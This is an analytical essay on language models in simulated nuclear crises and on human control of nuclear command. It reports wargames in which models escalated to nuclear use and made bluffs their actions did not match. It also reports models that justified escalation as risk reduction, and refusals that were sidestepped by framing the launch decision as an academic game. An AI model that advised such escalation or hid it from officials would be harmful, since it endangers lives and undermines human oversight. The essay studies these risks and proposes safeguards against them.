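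In 1993 American intelligence concluded, without using a chatbot, that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it, and it was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The United States refused to apologise. That dispute did not come close to war, which is a reason for some caution about the source who said that the 2026 episode almost started one. But an armed boarding during a war in the region would have been more dangerous than an agreed search in port. Chinese leaders would have had to decide why Americans had seized a ship over cargo it wasn't carrying. Remembering the *Yinhe*, they might well have found deliberate provocation easier to believe than a chatbot's mistake.

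## Simulated nuclear crises played by language models

In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot gave false information. A language model could also give bad advice based on accurate information, for example by recommending a nuclear threat when a negotiated settlement was available. Nobody can study this in real nuclear crises, so researchers put language models into simulated ones and record the models' choices.

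### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model lead eight invented countries through 14 simulated days. Each country chose daily from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

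In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Telling it to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and its nuclear actions from 0.08 per country per game to none. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the score by 48%.

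Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if an instruction of under 50 words can more than halve escalation, an official who wants aggressive options could probably use one to increase it just as easily. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the models may not have played the calmer games any better.

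### A tournament of nuclear crises

The best-known experiment is *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

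On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described in words and adapted from Kahn's ladder. The program gave each option a score, which it did not show the models. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000.

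In the accidents mentioned earlier, the program replaced a model's choice with an option up to three steps higher on the ladder. This had a 5–15% chance of happening whenever a model chose a nuclear alert or anything higher.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
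| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Each nuclear percentage is based on only 14 cases, a number Payne reached by counting a model's game against itself twice, once for each side. Claude's 86% and Gemini's 79% differ by a single case. The figures for tactical use may also be slightly too high, because a threat to destroy cities scores 850, more than an actual strike on a military target. A model that made such a threat without firing anything could therefore count as having reached the tactical level.

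No model ever chose any of the eight concessions below zero on the ladder, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The most accommodating move they made was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all moves.

Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the level of a nuclear alert or above. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents this figure as the rate of de-escalation after nuclear use, but most of the 268 actions must have been alerts, threats and demonstrations. For actions at or above the tactical level, *AI Arms and Influence* gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 out of 28) in another. Judging whether the threats had any effect would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

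### What 95% refers to

Press coverage focused on a figure of 95%, which Payne uses for two different things. In his main results, he gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Later, he gives it as the share of games in which tactical nuclear weapons were used.

The figures for mutual nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use can both be correct, because 95% of 21 games is about 20. The results by model imply that only one player in one game never made a nuclear signal, which leaves 20 games of mutual signalling. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, so tactical use could have occurred in at most 20 games. The figure for mutual signalling is safer to quote, since the figure for tactical use may include games with threats but no strikes.

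Accounts of the simulation give conflicting figures for tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* puts it at 95%. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives the same figure for games in which at least one side made nuclear signals, although that happened in every game. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical use in about 75% of games. That is close to 76%, the average of the three models' separate rates, but that average counts each player separately, so it isn't the share of games with tactical use.

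The share of games with nuclear use also makes it seem more frequent than it was. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical level at most 11% of the time. An average game contained about 31 moves. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being at that level, 96% of games would include at least one. That share would be even higher in longer games, so it depends as much on the length of the games as on the models. The low rate per move is only partly reassuring, since even one nuclear strike in a real crisis would be a disaster.

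All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two wars happened when the accident rule turned GPT-5.2's choices, a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, into attacks on the enemy's cities. The LessWrong post calls it "a huge red flag" that the rule caused twice as many all-out wars as the models did.

Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because leaders who fire nuclear weapons risk losing control. But the accidents could only escalate the conflict, and one of them jumped three steps, from strikes on military targets to the destruction of a capital. A misfire or a misunderstood order would be very unlikely to cause such a large jump. The rule also made accidents more likely for models that cautiously rated the risk of miscalculation as high.

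### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against the other models, and the median of its highest moves was 175, which meant placing tactical nuclear weapons near the front. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median rose to 900. It reached the tactical level in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one.

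Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. He can't check this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training. The deadline also may not be why the model escalated. Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline, which would have been a better test. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the model also read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack or overthrow its government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of these threats.

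The end of the game also removed the main reason for restraint, the threat of retaliation. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory on turn 15 would win the whole concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. In reality, the other state would still have had hundreds of warheads to retaliate with.

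The result still matters for testing models before officials use them, because a model that seems restrained in an exercise with no deadline may give different advice when it is told there is one.

### Rules that rewarded escalation

The scoring may explain much of the escalation. On each turn, the state that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a lead of five points won the game. If the opponent launched a major conventional offensive, which scored 80, a player that returned to its starting positions, which scored 0, would face a gap of 80, while one that made a minimal concession, which scored −5, would face a gap of 85. Conceding could help only if it persuaded the opponent to do less on later turns. The models did not know the scores, but they saw who gained territory after each turn and could learn from it.

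Payne suggests that training may prevent these models from learning to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation. Players were also told in the scenarios that backing down would drive away allies or invite challenges around the world, which reinforced the scoring's effect.

Another rule made small nuclear strikes attractive. In calculating territorial gains, a threat to destroy cities counted as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and as its full 850 afterward. Payne wanted to preserve the difference between threatening and acting, but under this rule the first use of a nuclear weapon more than doubled the threat's value.

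The games also lacked a reliable second strike. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A player that launched everything while its opponent held back could win before the opponent could retaliate, a situation hidden submarines are meant to prevent.

Some of the instructions came close to asking for nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, players read that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the regime-survival scenario, they read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The profile of State Beta's leader described him as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that consciously used its unpredictability as a tool, but several of the remarks he quotes come from games in which Gemini was playing this leader, so it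 was partly following its instructions.

Payne replies that each model played both states and that the models behaved differently with the same script. This is a good answer to the charge that the script determined everything, and it supports the finding that the models differ from one another. But it doesn't show how often any of them would recommend a nuclear strike under other rules.

### A benchmark with real countries

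*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent or scoring. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states. It could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models each answered 9,514 versions of the scenarios five times, producing 380,560 responses.

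Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 40% expected from choosing options at random. Almost all of the models' nuclear recommendations were for threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The answers were often unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement can be this low even when a model is fairly consistent, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on only 44% of prompts. It is more worrying that on 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek the share was 42%. An official who asked DeepSeek only once could receive a recommendation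 to threaten nuclear war that it would not repeat if asked again.

Asking a model the same question several times would expose this problem, but consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended nuclear options in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. These differences may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. They may also reflect stereotypes in the models' training text. Jensen and colleagues say that their design can't show which differences are appropriate. This uncertainty matters for proposals to have AI predict an adversary's decisions, because officials might not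 be able to tell a stereotype of North Korea from a good forecast until a crisis.

High-stakes wording had a smaller effect than Payne's deadlines seemed to have. When the team added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

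Multiple choice also leaves out some answers that models would give. When the team offered "None of the above" for a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all topics, the alternatives that models wrote mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them (such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve), as real advice often would.

### Asking in Japanese

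The language an official uses to ask a question can also change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times per language.

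When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha could win only by launching, the language made little difference, with 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of the English runs and 13% of the Japanese ones when Alpha was winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in either language.

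Touchent then varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Claude Sonnet and the version in which Alpha was winning. Every prompt now included an instruction to write all analysis in a specified language.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| **Prompt in Japanese** | 80% launched | 7% launched |

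The language of the reasoning affected the launch rate more than the language of the question did. But the same English prompt had produced a launch rate of only 40% before Touchent added the instruction to reason in English. Adding that one sentence, which had nothing to do with strategy, more than doubled the rate, a change about as large as the difference between English and Japanese reasoning. Some of the apparent effect of language may therefore be a more general sensitivity to wording.

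Touchent proposes that Japanese text carries associations with the atomic bombings that encourage moral reasoning. In the English runs with Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning contained moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the other 17. This is consistent with moral reasoning restraining the model, though the decision might instead have led to the vocabulary. The role of Hiroshima is more speculative, because the city's Japanese name appeared once in 8,646 responses and French also reduced Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning. For Gemini Pro, French and Portuguese raised the launch rate from 53% to 100%.

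An assessment in English is therefore a poor guide to how a model will advise officials who work in another language. Two governments using the same model in different languages could receive different advice about the same crisis. Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese, which would matter most for present nuclear rivalries.

### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 nuclear studies, so its results show how much depends on the test.

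| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence*, games without a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, games with a deadline | Reached that level in 100% of games |
| Touchent, English prompts | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation scenarios | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rows count different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a multiple-choice question offers one. Even so, these results don't support a single figure for how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons. It launched most readily where the rules guaranteed victory and ruled out retaliation, and least readily where it had nothing to win.

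How researchers frame a question can also remove a safeguard. Touchent reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. His launch rates therefore apply to models that had accepted the game framing. Refusals were rare in the benchmark, which asked models to advise a real state and named the options in general terms.

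AI Frontiers published a commentary in June 2026 arguing that such experiments test a situation that will never arise, because no political leader would surrender a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. This argument is persuasive about the launch decision but is a weaker reason to ignore the experiments, because a model could help staff draft the options long before a leader sees them. If the model suggests a nuclear threat in a fifth of cases, the list of options may include a threat that human drafters would have left out.

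Developers have already released successors to the models in these studies. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system an organisation plans to use, including its instructions, documents and tools. This seems more useful than relying on the published rates of an older model.

### Comparisons with human players

Payne's games can't show whether AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, because no people played them. The benchmark and Touchent's study also had no human players. The New York Post described AI models as more willing than humans in a headline that AI Frontiers quotes and calls accurate.

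Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people in *Human vs. Machine*, though their wargame had no nuclear options. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a crisis in which small Chinese vessels surrounded a US carrier group near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In separate runs, three OpenAI models simulated whole teams, including their discussions.

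Of the game's 21 actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Payne summarises the study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, while Lamparth and colleagues say only that they can be.

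The models were also poor at imitating particular kinds of people. Their simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths in the instructions made no significant difference. If current models share this weakness, they would be bad at predicting how one Chinese leader's behavior would differ from another's.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of graduate students who had played four exercises, on the Arctic, the Middle East, a wildfire, and tension between the United States, China and Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second.

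Each decision had between three and six options, so a player choosing at random would have matched the students 17–33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students no more often than chance, so a planner could not have used them to predict the students' next choices, even in a setting much simpler than a nuclear crisis. This doesn't mean the models chose worse, since the students were not experts and the exercises had no correct answers.

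Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk. An official who read only the justifications might have missed the escalation.

### Schelling, Kahn and Jervis

*AI Arms and Influence* presents its results as evidence about theories of escalation as well as about AI. Payne finds support for Schelling on commitment, Kahn on the escalation ladder and Jervis on misperception. The models wrote about credibility, rungs and spirals without detailed instruction in the theories, but their training data almost certainly included a great deal of Cold War strategy, and the prompts used phrases such as "escalation control". The models' use of Schelling's ideas is therefore weak evidence that he was right about people.

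The models' actions are better evidence than their words, but they don't clearly support Schelling either. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats, and its actions often didn't match them. Claude made 34, and its actions usually matched them more closely. Claude's threats succeeded 29% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27%, a much smaller difference than we would expect if credibility mattered as much as Schelling believed.

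The games were not a fair test of brinkmanship, however, because they left out its main element, a nuclear war that is worse than conceding. In the earlier formula, the most risk a state should bear is V / (V + D), where V is the gain from holding out and D is the extra loss from a nuclear war compared with conceding. That limit is normally low because D is far larger than V. In Payne's games, a player about to lose at a deadline would lose if it conceded and could do no worse by starting a nuclear war, so D was zero and the limit was 100%. The formula predicts late nuclear strikes like GPT-5.2's from a player that cares only about the result of the game.

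Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each side found the other credible, nuclear use came on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, each side also found the other credible, and the game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Two games with such different endings are weak evidence about credibility in general.

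Kahn expected escalation to pause at the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. The models in Payne's games described this line as important but often crossed it, and Payne concludes that they place the real firebreak higher, just before total war. Claude fits this description best. It threatened to destroy cities in 9 of its 14 games but never did so. Payne says that no explicit rule in Claude's training data distinguishes threatening cities from attacking them, but he has no access to the data, and strategists have written about that distinction for decades. In the benchmark, by contrast, models often threatened nuclear force but hardly ever used it. The results therefore conflict on whether language models respect the nuclear threshold, probably because the experiments' rules and instructions gave the models such different reasons to cross it.

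The evidence fits Jervis best. Like the leaders he studied, some of the models seemed to fit new information to what they already believed about a rival. GPT-5.2 predicted moves on average 43 points milder than its opponents made, while Gemini's predictions were 55 points too aggressive. In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had a record of not doing what it said, predicted that it would show restraint, and lost to a massive nuclear attack. In one of these games, Gemini also warned that the empty threats might be hiding a real strike.

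Even this resemblance may partly result from the simulation's design. The program reminded each model of its opponent's last five moves and any major deceptions, which encouraged it to expect similar behavior. Expecting restraint from GPT-5.2 was also reasonable after it had mostly held back for 18 turns. A wrong forecast alone doesn't prove misperception in Jervis's sense, which requires a player to ignore evidence that should have changed its mind.

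Language models could be more useful for developing theories than for confirming them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses the models to examine how players respond to structural features that matter in theories of international relations, without claiming that the models behave like leaders or states. Researchers could apply the same approach to nuclear crises by changing one rule at a time, for example by guaranteeing that the victim of an all-out attack can retaliate. If the models then stopped launching nuclear strikes, researchers would have a hypothesis to test on people, who have played far fewer of these games.

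## What human control of nuclear decisions covers

Language models launched nuclear strikes in these simulations because researchers gave them the authority to launch. No government says it will give them that authority, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control over nuclear use. Whether that promise makes war less likely depends on what "control" includes.

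### Authority and influence

A human *in* the loop must approve an action before it can proceed, while a human *on* the loop can stop an action that the machine will otherwise take. "Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard, but its definition is still disputed (SIPRI, 2026).

Most of the detailed work on defining human control comes from UN talks about conventional autonomous weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) summarises what states in those talks think a human operator needs: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to limit its targets, area and duration, change its mission and switch it off. Russia rejects the word "meaningful" as a description of human control, and any discussion of degrees of human involvement.

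For nuclear weapons, a useful distinction is between the authority to launch and influence over the information that the person with that authority receives. India formally separates the two. Only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies information for the decision. A program that drafted the executive council's briefing would have no authority to launch, but it could largely determine the political council's decision.

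A person can be in the loop and still make little difference. Suppose exercise planners insert 100 false AI assessments into a series of drills, and officers reject ten. The officers rule on every assessment but still approve 90% of the false ones.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a minimum standard that also covers AI's influence on human decisions. Under this standard, decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to guarantee when missiles may already have been launched.

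### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the American political scientist Peter Feaver described the central problem of nuclear command as the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give a proper order, and never to work otherwise. Steps towards one goal often make the other harder. Permissive action links, coded locks on weapons, stop a thief or a rogue officer, but also stop a loyal officer who can't get the code. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. This made retaliation more certain if Washington was destroyed, but also meant more people could start a nuclear war.

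Automation can help with either goal, depending on how engineers connect it. Suppose an officer carries out 95% of valid launch orders and 10% of false ones, and a program has the same error rates. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Who has to approve a launch | Valid orders carried out | False orders carried out |
|---|---|---|
| The officer alone | 95% | 10% |
| Both the officer and the program | About 90% | 1% |
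| Either the officer or the program | 99.75% | 19% |

A rule that keeps a human in the loop forbids either a human or a program from launching nuclear weapons alone, but allows a program to act as a second check. It therefore puts preventing unauthorised or mistaken launches ("never") ahead of ensuring that weapons can be launched when ordered ("always"). A state that expects its leaders to die in the first minutes of a war may want the opposite, because it could not retaliate if a launch needed the approval of leaders who were dead.

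The second check also catches fewer false orders if the officer relies on the program. If he approves whatever it approves, the share of false orders carried out rises from 1% back to 10%.

### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* counts China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as having affirmed human control. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The wording of the commitments varies a lot:

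| Commitment | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|
| France, the UK and the US, July 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| Pakistan, September 2024 | Nuclear decision-making |
| China and the US, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US law, 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions, which must require "positive human actions" |
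| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia, 2026 | A decisive human role in the nuclear field, under strict control by the country's leaders |

The first commitment comes from a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Pakistan made its commitment by endorsing the declaration of a summit on military AI, which France, the UK and the US also endorsed. Presidents Biden and Xi made theirs at a meeting in Lima. News On AIR (2026) reported the statement by India's foreign secretary.

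The word "informing" makes the 2022 commitment much broader than the one by Biden and Xi. At least on paper, it covers what influences the decision, while theirs covers only the final choice. The United States has kept this language under President Trump. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the US report to the 2026 NPT conference, in which the United States promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use. But in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. The two statements are compatible only if an officer who reads a program's output counts as controlling it.

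The American law is narrower because it covers carrying out a decision but not the information behind it. It also only states a policy. Members of Congress had introduced a stricter bill in 2023 that would have banned spending on the launch of a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system, but it did not pass.

Russia was the last of the seven to make a statement. In December 2024 the commander of its land-based missile forces said only that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Russia's 2026 report to the NPT conference states that technological progress does not change the human role. The newsletter *Messages from Moscow* identifies no earlier Russian commitment of this kind.

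These promises were all still on record in 2026, but they are political statements that a government can drop, and none includes details of how it will work in practice. Kimball said in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on the subject. Attempts to spread the principle have also met objections. The first draft of an American declaration on military AI in 2023 repeated the 2022 language, but the published version omits it. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried that endorsing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

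The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution also put the subject back on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

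The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, and according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, the other nuclear weapon states either opposed it or abstained. The resolution asks for human control of the whole command system, not just the decision to launch, and calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons, so these votes don't necessarily mean that the states want machines to launch weapons. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it feared a step towards global regulation of the technology. That resolution passed by 167 to 5, and the United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

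### What a ban on automated launch would change

Suppose all nine states agreed never to let a machine order a nuclear launch, and kept their word. The effect would differ greatly between the routes to war that escalation theory describes:

| Route to nuclear war | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Threats handed to machines | Removes them |
| False alarms | Stops a machine from acting on one, but not a leader who believes it |
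| Fear of a first strike | Removes the fear of an automated launch, but not the fear that a rival can find one's missiles |
| Conventional attacks on nuclear forces | None |
| Misread signals | Very little, since software could still move ships or raise alert levels |
| Misjudged intentions | None |

The historical record supports this. People made the final decisions in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, on submarine B-59 and during Able Archer. The ban would not have prevented any of these incidents, but it would have ensured that a person who could doubt the evidence was still involved, which helped to end them safely.

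The widest gap in human control is in conventional war. American policy requires a human in the loop for nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons. The stricter rule would therefore not apply to a program that recommended a conventional strike on a radar serving China's nuclear forces.

A rival could hardly verify the ban. Satellites can count silos, but they can't detect a program that can send a launch order. Inspectors could watch missile crews turn their keys, but they would also have to confirm that there was no other way to launch. Allowing that check would mean opening the launch network to an enemy, which might learn how to block retaliation.

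Verification matters less when a state automates its forces to frighten a rival, because the state has to tell the rival and would therefore break the ban openly. A state that automates because it fears losing its leaders can keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. The ban would therefore work best against automated coercion and worst against a hidden system for retaliation.

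### Would any state hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that states have such strong reasons to keep the launch decision under human control that a promise to do so changes almost nothing. Leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, authority over nuclear weapons rests with one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Chinese military AI is meant to strengthen control from Beijing. Nuclear war also needs AI less than conventional war does, because most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed to human control so easily because neither had ever considered giving the decision to AI. The real danger, it argues, is that AI will lead people to choose war by driving arms races, encouraging misjudgements and enabling weapons that leave less time to think.

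Some of the evidence for this is weak. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 published AI requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But China would probably keep such a request secret, so we would expect to find none even if the military had made one. The argument about leaders' self-confidence is stronger, and it fits the behaviour of governments so far.

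It fits less well if the leader expects to be dead. A machine that acts only after his death takes no decision away from him, and he may see it as a way to extend his control. Soviet leaders had Perimeter built for this reason, though they kept officers in the system. Coercive advantage is another possible motive, although the experiments on automated threats give it only mixed support. In the wargame on cyber vulnerabilities described earlier, some groups delegated or automated launch authority after learning that their command system was vulnerable. They had not planned to do so at the start, so a state's reasons can change during a crisis.

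Such a change is more plausible in Pakistan than in the United States. In May 2025, only eight months after Pakistan endorsed human control, an Indian cruise missile hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. They infer that Pakistan has a significant incentive to use more AI to respond faster. No leader can make a considered decision in 45 seconds, so Pakistan would have to automate its response or ensure that its weapons and commanders could survive a hit. The second option is much safer, but it costs more and takes years.

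AI Frontiers is probably right that no government plans to automate nuclear launch today, and that human choices are the larger danger. That is also why a promise not to automate launch would be easy to make now. If a frightened government later considered automation, officials who opposed it could cite that promise.

### Safeguards and the dangers they address

**Fail-safe reviews** address accidents and false alarms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In February 2026, 75 former ministers, defence chiefs and other senior figures asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen these safeguards (Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, *Group Statement*, 2026). They also wanted the five nuclear powers within the NPT to consider a joint statement of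 support at that year's review conference (European Leadership Network, 2026). The conference ended without a consensus document.

A state can review its own systems without trusting anyone, which makes this the most practical proposal. In 1980, good reviewers might have noticed that NORAD's test message looked exactly like an attack report. But if Sagan is right about complex systems, reviewers will not foresee every interaction. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that AI undermines the usual assumption that engineers can test a system adequately before using it. Reviewers should also trace the sources of information, not just check nuclear equipment, because the false report about the Chinese ship came from an analyst using a chatbot outside any nuclear system.

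**Independent warning channels** address false alarms and automation bias. At least one stream of sensor data would reach officers without passing through the software that merges the others, so its errors would be independent of that software's. But the channels will sometimes disagree, and officers will need time to find out why. Labeling AI-generated assessments would also help, because two reports that rely on the same model should not count as two sources.

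**Limits on AI near nuclear command** vary in what they achieve. Kimball wants states to keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent an automatic launch, and engineers could check a physical disconnection more easily than software, but a person could still pass a false warning to the president. He would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, including new targets during a war. This would limit AI's influence on leaders by keeping them from receiving a list of options that a program had written under time pressure. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, because states could otherwise avoid it by calling their vehicles conventional.

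Critics of such limits think they would prevent uses of AI that make war less likely. Peters, who also opposes letting machines choose targets or order a launch, wants planners to have the AI forecasts of enemy reactions described earlier. A blanket ban would also rule out software that might dismiss false missile tracks or defend command networks against intruders, and AI that could help verify disarmament, which even the UN resolution welcomes. Kimball and Peters disagree over a narrower question, the use of AI in drafting options. A planner who asks a program to rank ten strikes by the risk of Chinese retaliation has not let it select a target, but he will probably look hardest at the strike it ranks first.

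One compromise would be to let software flag an alarm as possibly false but never raise the alert level by itself. Like a rule to wait for radar confirmation, this would pose little risk to a state with secure submarines. But a state with vulnerable missiles could lose its arsenal if an enemy caused the software to flag a real attack as possibly false.

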